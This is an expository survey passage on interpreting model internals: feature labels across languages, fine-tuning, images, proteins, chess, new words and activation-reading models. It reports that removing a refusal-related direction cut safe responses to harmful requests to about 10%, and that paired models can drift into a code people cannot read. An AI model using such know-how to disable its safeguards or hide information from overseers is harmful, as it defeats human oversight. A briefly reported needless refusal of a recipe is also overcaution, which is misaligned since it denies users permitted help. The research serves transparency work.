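Comparing languages is harder than comparing datasets because translation changes the wording and often the script. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian to separate these changes. Serbian is written every day in both Latin and Cyrillic, and a program can convert one script into the other by fixed rules without changing the language, wording or meaning.

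Karne took 300 sentences of news, educational and travel writing from a translation benchmark. Each sentence had four forms: English, Russian, Serbian in Latin script and Serbian in Cyrillic. Each form also had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length, for 3,600 texts in all. Native speakers checked the paraphrases and corrected those that changed the meaning or sounded unnatural.

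Karne used Gemma 3 27B with a public dictionary of 16,384 features for each layer, and recorded which features were active on the last token of each text. The overlap between two texts is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one (intersection over union, or IoU).

| Texts compared | What differs | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian in Latin and Cyrillic | Script | 0.73 |
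| English original and paraphrase | Wording | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | Language | 0.50 |
| English original and Russian paraphrase | Script, language and wording | 0.39 |
| English original and unrelated Russian sentence | All of these and meaning | 0.13 |

If two texts each activate 20 features, an overlap of 0.39 means they share about 11, and 0.13 means they share between 4 and 5. Many features therefore seem to respond to meaning, whatever the language.

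Karne then tested individual features. To qualify for a given sentence, a feature had to fire on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase. Its label on Neuronpedia also had to describe content, not spelling, script or a particular language. The labels came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a second model sorted them, rejecting a third. For every remaining pair of feature and sentence, Karne checked whether the feature also fired on the other versions:

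miss rate = pairs in which the feature doesn't fire on the new version ÷ all pairs

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features failed to fire on an average of 30.1% of the Serbian versions across the two scripts, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. One feature in layer 40, labelled "Olympic athletes", fired on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian but not in Cyrillic. Still, the layer-53 features fired on about 70% of the Serbian versions, compared with only about 5% of unrelated sentences, so their labels are still useful in Serbian.

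Karne suggests that features are less reliable on forms the model has seen less often. English accounts for roughly 40–45% of pages in a large web archive, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%, and a 2016 estimate puts about 70% of Serbian usage in Latin script. The miss rates rise in the same order as these shares fall. But the figures describe the web, not Gemma's training data. A dictionary trained mostly on English could also produce this order, even if the model treated the languages more equally.

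### How far the miss rates can be trusted

The fourfold difference arises partly because Karne chose features that had already fired on the English original, which made them more likely to fire on its paraphrase. Karne therefore treats the size of the gap between languages as an upper bound. The Russian original is also a rewording of a selected text, and the Serbian rate is only about twice the Russian rate.

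The comparison between scripts is fairer because neither Serbian version was used in the selection. At layer 53, the miss rate was 1.35 times as high in Cyrillic as in Latin script (95% confidence interval 1.23 to 1.48). Unfamiliarity with Cyrillic letters can't be the whole explanation, since every feature had fired on a Russian sentence. Tokenisation might contribute, because the same Serbian text takes about 15% more tokens in Cyrillic. Karne found that differences in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap between the scripts, but that check averaged over all layers and didn't examine the misses at layer 53.

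Reading only the last token is a more serious limitation. The last token of a sentence is usually a full stop, and a feature for athletes might fire on the word for "skier" but be inactive by the end. Karne counts this as a miss even though the feature detected the concept. Other ways of combining the tokens separated related from unrelated texts less cleanly, so the miss rates depend on the choice to read only the last token.

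A feature may also miss a concept because it responds too weakly, since each feature in this dictionary has a threshold below which its activation becomes zero. At layer 31, the typical active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, so a 40% drop in strength would switch it off. Karne also notes that a more general, related feature may fire in place of the missing one. The model might then still represent the concept, but someone watching only the original feature would not see it.

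In Karne's own inspection of 60 misses, the label at least partly fitted the feature's top-activating examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired in English and Russian on a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Judging by the label, the feature arguably should not have fired on this sentence in any language. Such labels are incomplete in every language. We can't use the 58% to correct the miss rates, because Karne didn't check how often the concept was present when the features did fire.

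The ratio between the scripts was about the same when Karne dropped the requirement that labels describe content. The study is therefore better evidence about how features behave across languages than about how often their labels are wrong. The main pattern also appeared in smaller Gemma 3 models. In the smallest, which has 1 billion parameters, the Serbian miss rate reached 53.8%. Nobody has repeated the label test on another family of models. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that relatively little work checks whether interpretability findings keep their meaning or causal role across languages, although directions that control refusal appear to transfer.

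### Labels carried over to a fine-tuned model

Companies usually fine-tune a language model after its main training, for example to make it follow instructions. Training and labelling a new dictionary each time is expensive, so researchers often reuse the old one. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reused the original model's dictionary unchanged and relied on its features still being meaningful after fine-tuning.

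In 2024, *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* reported that dictionaries trained on two base models worked about as well on the chat versions as dictionaries trained on the chat versions. Dictionaries trained on a third base model, Gemma v1 2B, didn't transfer. These tests measured how well a dictionary preserves the model's predictions, which it could do while using different features.

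Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, found evidence of this in six models. Reconstruction was only about 7–9% worse when they applied the old dictionaries to the chat models. But on the roughly 13–17% of tokens where the two versions' activations differed most, the overlap in active features, calculated as in Karne's study, was only 0.1 to 0.5.

Galichin and colleagues picked the 64 features of Gemma 2 2B that responded most selectively to harmful requests, once in the original model and once in the chat model. Only five features were in both groups. When they removed a direction built from the chat model's 64 features, the share of safe responses to harmful requests fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. They didn't test any labels, but for most of the chat model's 64 features, the original model's examples would have given a labeler no reason to mention harmful requests.

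Cosine similarity, the usual check for whether fine-tuning has changed a model's activations, can miss shifts in its dictionary features. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on several tasks. The model's activations before and after always had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96. The dictionary's feature activations changed far more, with a similarity of 0.557 at layer 22 after training on a reasoning task. Thresholds may exaggerate the difference, since a small change in the model's activations can switch a feature on or off, but people using the labels care about whether a feature is on or off.

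Fine-tuning can also make an old dictionary unusable. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) applied the dictionary from the original CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to several fine-tuned versions.

| Version of CLIP | Variance the dictionary leaves unexplained | Original features preserved |
|---|---|---|
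| Original | 22% | 100% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 128% | 19% |
| Average of original and fine-tuned weights | 65% | 43% |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for changing activations | 23% | 67% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the reconstruction was worse than predicting zero. The last row is more worrying for labels, because the dictionary worked almost as well as before even though a third of the features had changed, so good reconstruction is not enough to justify keeping the old labels.

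Morelli and colleagues propose fine-tuning that discourages the model from activating features it didn't use before. Another option is a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for the model before and after fine-tuning. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this lets researchers track concepts that change or appear during fine-tuning. An explainer could then be given examples from each version separately. If its explanations differed, one label might not fit both versions.

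### Labels written from text and applied to images

Some models process images by converting patches of a picture into vectors and feeding them to a language model as if they were tokens. Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, connected an image model to Gemma 2 2B by training a linear layer between them, leaving both models unchanged. The language model's dictionary and labels, all based on text, still applied to it.

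In each layer, GPT-4o checked the labels of the three features that the image activated most strongly and judged whether any of them strongly matched something in the picture. Matches became common only around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the labels mostly did not describe the image, even though the same features and labels were in use.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, found the same late improvement in Gemma models, but in Llama 3.1 8B the match rate stayed low in every layer. They then trained the connecting layer to produce vectors that the text dictionary could reconstruct, which roughly tripled the match rate for Gemma 2 2B and raised Llama's to a similar level. Changing the labelled features also changed how the model described particular objects, for instance from a cat on a couch to a dog. Because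 the researchers trained the system to fit the labels, this is a way to build a more readable model, not evidence that text labels hold in existing ones.

A feature labelled "cat" could also match an image of a cat as a whole while firing most strongly on the background. With CLIP as the image model, only 20% of the matched features fired most strongly on a patch showing the right object, compared with 93% for DINOv2.

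Two studies that trained dictionaries on both text and images found differences in what features mean across the two. In *Line of Sight* (2025), people judged whether a feature's text and image examples had the same meaning, and the meanings matched more often in later layers. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) scored how close features come to having a single meaning and reported 0.869 for text but 0.492 for images in layer 15 of one model. A label based on a feature's text examples may therefore miss much of what the feature responds to in images.

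### Testing labels more widely and stating the range

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended testing interpretations on several datasets. Karne extends this to languages, suggesting that explainers receive top-activating examples in more than one language and that databases flag features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts. Neither of Karne's suggestions has been tested yet. The BERT results suggest selecting examples separately for each language, because the strongest overall might all be in English. For label scores, van der Ben and colleagues propose a stability check and a minimum list of details to report.

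The language of the explanation is a separate problem. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) asked models to point to the words behind their answers and explain them. When the input was in another language and the explanation was in English, the cited words could match people's choices more closely while having less effect on the model's answer. They recommend auditing explanations in the language of the input. Their study didn't involve feature labels, but it is a reason not to treat a convincing English description as evidence about text in other languages.

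A label could also include the range over which somebody has tested it, such as "Olympic athletes; tested in English, Russian and Serbian; less reliable in Serbian Cyrillic". The texts for such tests can be inexpensive. Karne paid six native speakers $125–$200 each, at most $1,200 in total, to check the paraphrases, and other researchers can reuse the sentences on any model. But 300 sentences test only a small part of a dictionary. Karne's final sample at layer 53 included 555 of the 16,384 features, about 3%, so most labels would need sentences on other topics.

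Stating the languages and datasets where a label holds makes the label more accurate, but it doesn't make the feature more reliable. Someone who wants to detect violent content in Serbian would still need a feature, or a group of features, that works in both Cyrillic and Latin script.

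## Labelling features when people lack the concept

Some features are hard to label because the labeller doesn't know enough. A biochemist would recognise a "Nudix box", a short pattern of amino acids that occurs in one family of enzymes, but most people would have to give it a vaguer label. In other cases, experts have the concept but nobody has recorded that it applies to a particular example. A model may also have learned a pattern that nobody has a concept for.

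An expert or a specialist database can supply a missing word, and a second database or an experiment can confirm a missing record. A missing concept is harder to supply because no list contains it. Models of proteins, genomes and chess are useful for studying all three problems because they can learn from sequences or games without training on anything people have written about them.

### Matching features to a protein database

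A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats it as a sentence in which each amino acid is a token. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of one such model, ESM-2. This version has 8 million parameters and six layers, and they trained a dictionary of 10,240 features for each layer.

They then matched the features to a fixed list of concepts, much as Bau and colleagues had done with images. The 433 concepts came from Swiss-Prot, a protein database with expert-reviewed entries. The concepts included binding sites, structural patterns and domains, which are sections of a protein with their own structure or function.

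Simon and Zou scored each match by F1, which combines precision and recall, but the usual recall would have been misleading. One feature fires on two particular positions in tyrosine recombinases, a family of enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. It found both positions in all 45 examples in the test set and had perfect precision. But the database annotates the whole domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's recall was only 0.011. They therefore still measured precision by amino acid but counted recall by domain:

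recall = annotated domains in which the feature fires at least once ÷ all annotated domains

This change raises the feature's F1 from about 0.02 to 1. The adjustment is reasonable, but it means that the label "tyrosine recombinase domain" describes which proteins activate the feature and gives little information about where in the protein it fires.

A feature counted as matched if its F1 was above 0.5 on 25,000 proteins and again on another 25,000. This threshold is fairly low, because a feature that fires in every annotated domain can pass with a precision slightly over one-third. Almost two-thirds of the amino acids that activate it could then lie outside the annotation.

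In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, while no layer had more than 46 matching neurons. The features covered up to 143 different concepts, compared with 15 for the neurons. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights, no feature matched any of the concepts, although hundreds still responded to single types of amino acid. A random network therefore fails this test, but random networks pass some detection tests on text.

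Across the layers, Swiss-Prot concepts provided labels for fewer than 20% of the features, and some of those labels were too narrow. For example, three features received the label for the beta barrel (a cylinder-shaped structure) of one group of receptors. One feature was that specific (F1 of 0.998), but the other two (0.793 and 0.611) responded to beta barrels more generally.

A language model can supply some of the missing words. For each of 1,200 features, Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the database entries of proteins with different levels of activation and asked it to describe the feature. Claude then used the description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature, and the median correlation with the true activations was 0.72. One feature detected a hexapeptide beta helix, a structure that biologists have named but Swiss-Prot doesn't annotate. However, Claude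 could also read the database entries of the test proteins, so the correlation depends partly on how well people have already described those proteins.

Simon and Zou also used an intervention to distinguish features that fire on the same amino acid. In collagen-like proteins, every third amino acid is glycine, and three features fire on this repeating pattern. Other features fire on glycine anywhere. When they turned up a repeating-pattern feature at one glycine, the model became more likely to predict another glycine three positions later. Turning up a general glycine feature affected only the position they had changed. "Glycine" would therefore be an incomplete label for the three repeating-pattern features.

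### Gaps in the database

When a feature fires where the database has no annotation, either the label is wrong or the database is incomplete. Feature 939 fires on a single amino acid in the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix annotation. In the remaining protein, the region around the activated amino acid closely resembled the annotated regions, and the protein's entry in InterPro, another protein database, refers to a Nudix motif. A different feature revealed a missing annotation for the peptidase S1 domain, and InterPro confirmed that the protein has this domain.

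Simon and Zou hadn't used InterPro to label the features, so it provides a real check, though not a laboratory test. It shows only that the motif is somewhere in the protein, and it works largely by comparing sequences with known families. Cammarata and colleagues had no outside record to consult when they suspected that their curve neuron was detecting curves they had missed.

Missing annotations also make labels score too low. Suppose a feature fires in 100 proteins and 80 of them are annotated as containing a particular motif, for a precision of 80%. If 15 of the other 20 turn out to contain the motif, the correct figure is 95%. We can't assume that unannotated proteins contain the motif before checking them, though, or every false positive would count as a discovery.

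Another feature responds to a family of bacterial enzymes that attach sugars to other molecules. In one of these enzymes, the amino acids that activate the feature are right next to the known binding sites. Simon and Zou suggested that related enzymes, for which the database lists no binding sites, have them in the corresponding places, but this prediction still needs confirmation.

Gaps like these are common because annotation is slow. To identify a motif by experiment, researchers have to find protein regions that share a function and then align them. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database contained only about 350 motifs as of 2025. If a feature's pattern isn't among them, that is equally weak evidence that the pattern is new or that it is meaningless.

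Features can also respond to both known and unknown patterns. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes features of a model that predicts how well nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, withstand heat. Features associated with high stability fired on disulfide bonds and other parts that biologists already knew to be important, but also on amino acids that nobody had previously linked to stability. The matches with known biology make the features more credible, but the new amino acids' role in stability is unconfirmed until somebody tests it. Experts still had to do a lot of manual analysis to work out what the features meant.

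### Larger models, genomes and mutations

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the method to a larger model, the 3-billion-parameter version of ESM-2 used by the structure-prediction system ESMFold. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used protein features to suggest hypotheses about biological mechanisms.

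*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells. Of the 82,525 live features in its 18 layers, 43,241 (52.4%) had a statistically significant match in at least one of five biological databases. This figure isn't comparable with Simon and Zou's 20%. A significant match means that the genes that activate a feature belong to a known group more often than chance would predict, which can be true even if most of those genes are outside the group. The other 39,284 features may represent something the databases lack, or nothing in particular.

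The evidence is thinner for genomes. Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA, and Brixi and colleagues found that features from its sparse autoencoder can pick out prophages, stretches of viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. *Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* (2026) searched a public dictionary of 32,768 Evo 2 features for ones associated with antimicrobial resistance, comparing the features' average activations in regions with and without the relevant annotation. But the researchers selected and displayed the features using the same data, and with so many to choose from, some would separate the two groups by chance. They describe the results as candidate associations. A linear classifier they trained directly on the model's activations was tested more rigorously, reaching an F1 of 0.823 on held-out data.

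*Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for genome models, instead uses regression to link features to measurements such as the presence of a motif. The paper describes this as an initial step, not a fully validated tool for biological discovery.

The best laboratory evidence concerns missense variants, mutations that replace one amino acid in a protein with another and are involved in many genetic diseases. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* (2026) labelled features with terms such as "ATP binding site" and identified the positions where each variant pushed them below their normal activation. The more positions a variant affected in this way, the more function the protein lost in deep mutational scanning, a laboratory method for measuring the effects of many mutations. The researchers hadn't used these measurements to train or label the features.

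So the features track something that matters in real proteins. But this result doesn't show that each label is correct, because a mislabelled feature could still stop activating when a mutation damages the site it responds to.

| What the label or feature suggests | Independent check |
|---|---|
| An unannotated protein contains a Nudix motif | InterPro refers to one somewhere in the protein |
| Certain bacterial enzymes have binding sites at particular positions | None yet |
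| Certain amino acids stabilise nanobodies | Earlier findings for some, none yet for the new ones |
| A group of genes belongs to a known process | Statistical comparison with five databases |
| A DNA region is associated with antimicrobial resistance | None, because selection and display used the same data |
| A mutation silences features at functional sites | Laboratory measurements of lost function, but no separate test of each label |

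### Scoring agreement with experts

Fields without a database like Swiss-Prot need another way to record what experts look for. *The FIX Benchmark* (2024), whose name stands for "Features Interpretable to eXperts", provides datasets and scoring rules for cosmology, psychology and medicine. Its "features" are parts of the input, such as pixels or words, and not parts of a network. A method sorts them into groups, and the benchmark measures how well the groups fit criteria from experts. *T-FIX* (2025), which extends the idea to written explanations, gives the formula:

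FIX score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_d) ÷ d

Here d is the number of parts in the input, and aᵢ is the average expert score of the groups that contain part i, or 0 if no group contains it.

Suppose an input has four parts. A group with parts 1 and 2 has an expert score of 0.9, a group with parts 2 and 3 has 0.5, and part 4 is in no group. Each part gets the average score of its groups, so the parts get 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0, and the FIX score is their average, 0.525. A method that finds one excellent group and ignores the rest of the input doesn't get a high score.

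A researcher could apply this to a feature inside a network by grouping the parts of the input where it fires. A high score would suggest that experts have a concept for the feature, even if the researcher doesn't know the word. A low score would be harder to interpret. The benchmark uses criteria that experts in each field generally accept and does not yet address disagreements between experts, so a useful pattern that no expert had noticed would score as badly as a meaningless one.

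### Human concepts in AlphaZero

Researchers can look for such patterns in chess, because players have written down their concepts for centuries and the best programs now play far better than people. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) examines whether its network had nevertheless learned human concepts.

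They defined each concept as something a program can calculate from a position, such as whether a player still has both bishops. Some concepts came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept and layer, they trained a linear probe to find a direction that predicts the concept, much as Kim and colleagues had done for stripes. They tested the probes on positions they hadn't used for training.

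The probes could predict many of the concepts well from the trained network, but typically not from the raw input or from the network before training. Accuracy often began to rise after about 32,000 training steps. Across the network's 20 main layers, it usually levelled off by the tenth. AlphaZero's piece values also moved close to those in ordinary chess teaching.

McGrath and colleagues looked at the probe's largest errors in predicting Stockfish's overall score for a position. In all 12 of these positions where the probe was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. The researchers think that AlphaZero's network partly takes such exchanges into account, whereas Stockfish leaves them to its search. If so, "Stockfish's score" would be a good label for the direction on most positions, but it would not reflect this difference.

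The later layers were much harder to match to human concepts. An unsupervised method found patterns in their activations, but most of these remained unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that human concepts could be detected with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers of a transformer that plays at grandmaster level, but with only 50–65% accuracy in deeper layers, and describes the deeper representations as alien. McGrath and colleagues had also suggested that later layers might mainly compute which move to choose, so failing to find concepts from a human list in a layer doesn't establish that it contains new ones.

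### Teaching new concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for new concepts directly. They began with positions on which two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves, since these were likely to involve knowledge that the program had learned late. In each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a sparse, non-zero direction v such that

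v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ is the same for a worse line. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something. Other positions in which the same direction separates the chosen line from a worse one serve as examples of the concept.

This produces many directions. Schut and colleagues used two filters to remove those that represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position.

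To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers used as a student an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's best move on fewer than 20% of the concept's examples. They trained the student on some of the examples, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

**Novelty.** They extracted one set of directions from AlphaZero's games and another from human games, and tried to rebuild v from k directions in each set:

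novelty = error using the human directions − error using AlphaZero's directions

A concept passed only if its novelty was positive for every value of k tested. This filter removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first. At these rates, 24 out of 1,000 initial directions would pass the first filter, and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty score compares a concept only with games, so it can't rule out that someone had already thought of the idea without playing it.

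Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each worked on three or four concepts in three phases, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. They first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody gave them names or descriptions of the concepts.

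| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. Results got better on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error can't be right if each concept counts once, because the smallest standard error consistent with these counts is about 0.32. The gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors, rather than the seven implied by the reported figure, which is still encouraging for such a small study.

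A bigger problem is that the study had no control condition for the grandmasters. The student network learned more from a concept's examples than from random positions, but nobody tried teaching grandmasters with random AlphaZero positions. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves. They think this is less likely because players this strong routinely search for moves that aren't obvious.

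One concept shows how hard these ideas are to name. In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king enough for White to sacrifice the queen a few moves later. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared to push a pawn in front of its own king. The researchers describe the concept as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses to achieve strategic and defensive goals, and admit it isn't immediately clear what the examples have in common. Their description would fit much of ordinary chess. Yet the grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

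This is why teaching can provide evidence that a direction has meaning even when people have no name for it. If the direction picked out positions with nothing in common, studying some of them shouldn't help anybody solve the others. Success on new puzzles therefore suggests that the direction marks a real pattern and that people can learn it. A detection test works similarly, but gives the judge a phrase instead of the examples a grandmaster receives. When the only available phrase is vague, examples may convey more of the meaning.

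A correct answer shows that the player chose the same move as AlphaZero, but not necessarily on the same basis. The method also requires practice material and a way to recognise correct answers. Chess has both, but someone who learned to recognise an unfamiliar protein pattern would still need an experiment to find out what the pattern does.

### New words for machine concepts

People usually coin words for the concepts they share. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose deliberately coining words for the concepts of AI models. They argue that a familiar label encourages people to assume that the machine's concept is the same as theirs. If researchers find a neuron that tracks sentiment, for example, a new term such as "sentiment-M" would remind them that the neuron's concept probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't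 discovered. A short word is also easier to combine with others than a paragraph of explanation.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that we may be able to describe any new concept with the words we already have, but they think that this would be too cumbersome. Without the word "house", we would have to describe a house each time, and we would have no easy way to form "houseboat". They also expect machine concepts to become less like ours once models exceed human abilities, and AlphaZero gives this view some support.

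One method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, so the model's behaviour doesn't change when the word is absent. The training data contain requests that use the word, each with a preferred and a rejected response.

In one experiment, researchers trained a new word to capture what a Gemma model rates as a good response. They had Gemma rate several of its own responses to each request, then trained the word on the highest- and lowest-rated ones. When they used the word to ask for an "extremely" good response, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average. When they asked for an "extremely not" good one, the average was 3.2, and Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe. The word could therefore combine with "extremely" and "not", although the difference in ratings was modest.

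In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly. They trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, and asked Gemma 3 4B what each word meant. Another model condensed Gemma's answers into a description. To test a description or synonym, they put it in the prompt in place of the new word and measured how much of the intended change it produced. A score of 100% means it produced as much change as the training examples show.

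| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Some synonyms worked even though a person would never have chosen them. The researchers call these machine-only synonyms. In an informal test, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4.

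Other synonyms may reflect the method more than the concept. Training of the new word for frequent use of "like" started from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for the new word were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These synonyms had almost no effect on how often Gemma used "like", so they probably came from the starting embedding.

A description can also work without being accurate. The training examples for "wrong answers" were simply incorrect responses. The description told the model to be confused or unhelpful, and to reply with a random word or string of characters. This made the model's answers even more wrong than the training examples, which explains the 127%, but anyone who read the description would misunderstand the original concept.

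The main objection to new words is that people can use them without understanding them, and an experiment by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues supports it. They trained a word for responses to which a stronger Gemini model assigns a higher probability than to a reference response. When they used the word, 67% of responses met this standard, compared with 28% when they gave the model examples instead. A user could ask for such responses and usually get them without knowing why Gemini assigns them a higher probability. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that we can refer to a concept without understanding it, and say that a successful new word must name something just beyond what people already know.

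The grandmaster study suggests a way to test whether a new word works as a label for people. Researchers could show people responses that do and don't fit the word, then ask them to sort responses they haven't seen. If they can't, the word is still useful for controlling the model, but people can't yet use it as a label.

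## Describing a whole internal state in sentences

A label names one feature, but an activation can combine hundreds of features, and a list of their labels doesn't show how they are related. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models to take activations as input and describe them, or answer questions about them, in ordinary sentences. A sentence can express a relation, such as "the user is a Russian speaker writing in English", and this method doesn't require training a dictionary first. But the description comes from another large network, so it is hard to tell which phrases reflect the activation and which have no basis in it.

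### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know, for example from an instruction in the original prompt. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added two kinds of task to this training: classification and predicting the text around an activation. Each addition improved the results, even on tests very unlike the training data. In one demonstration, a model had learned to play Taboo, giving hints about the word "tree" without using it. The oracle identified both the model's goal and the secret word.

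A correct answer from an oracle may reveal little about the activation. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text. If asked whether the user is a doctor, it might recover the words "my patients" and infer that the user is a doctor, even if the original model never made that inference.

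The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained simple oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a response on bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an unrelated reason involving memorable brand names.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own method, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), does without questions. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. A second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. The closer it gets, the better the text scores, so nobody needs to know in advance what the activation contains. The steps are as follows:

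1. The researchers choose one layer of the model under study, often about two-thirds of the way through. They record its activations on a large body of text and rescale each one to length 1.
2. The verbalizer is a copy of the model. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and includes a placeholder token, whose embedding the researchers replace with a scaled version of the activation h. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in total.
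3. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the chosen layer. It reads the passages, and a learned linear adjustment turns its activation at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of h.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring ĥ closer to h.

Plain copies of the model can't do this. The verbalizer has never received a late-layer activation in place of a word, so at first it writes nonsense. The researchers therefore began with supervised training. They cut passages off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarize what a language model would be attending to there. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned the reverse.

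Reinforcement learning comes next. The verbalizer writes descriptions of an activation, the reconstructor tries each one, and training makes the verbalizer more likely to write the kind that worked. In simplified form,

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖² − βK

The first term is the reconstruction error. With this term alone, the two models could develop a code that no person could read. The second term discourages this. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the supervised stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns by ordinary regression from the verbalizer's latest descriptions.

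The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that ignored the text and always output h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs typically scored 0.3–0.4 after the supervised stage, and the finished ones scored about 0.6–0.8. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors.

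An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the squared error that would result from always outputting the average. Since √0.3 ≈ 0.55, the typical distance between ĥ and h is still more than half of what it would be in that case. As with dictionaries, the missing part may affect the model more or less than its size suggests.

### Changing a planned rhyme

The clearest causal test used a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude Opus 4.6 normally continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Earlier work had found that a smaller Claude model represents possible rhymes before it starts the second line. Consistent with this, the NLA's text for the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit.

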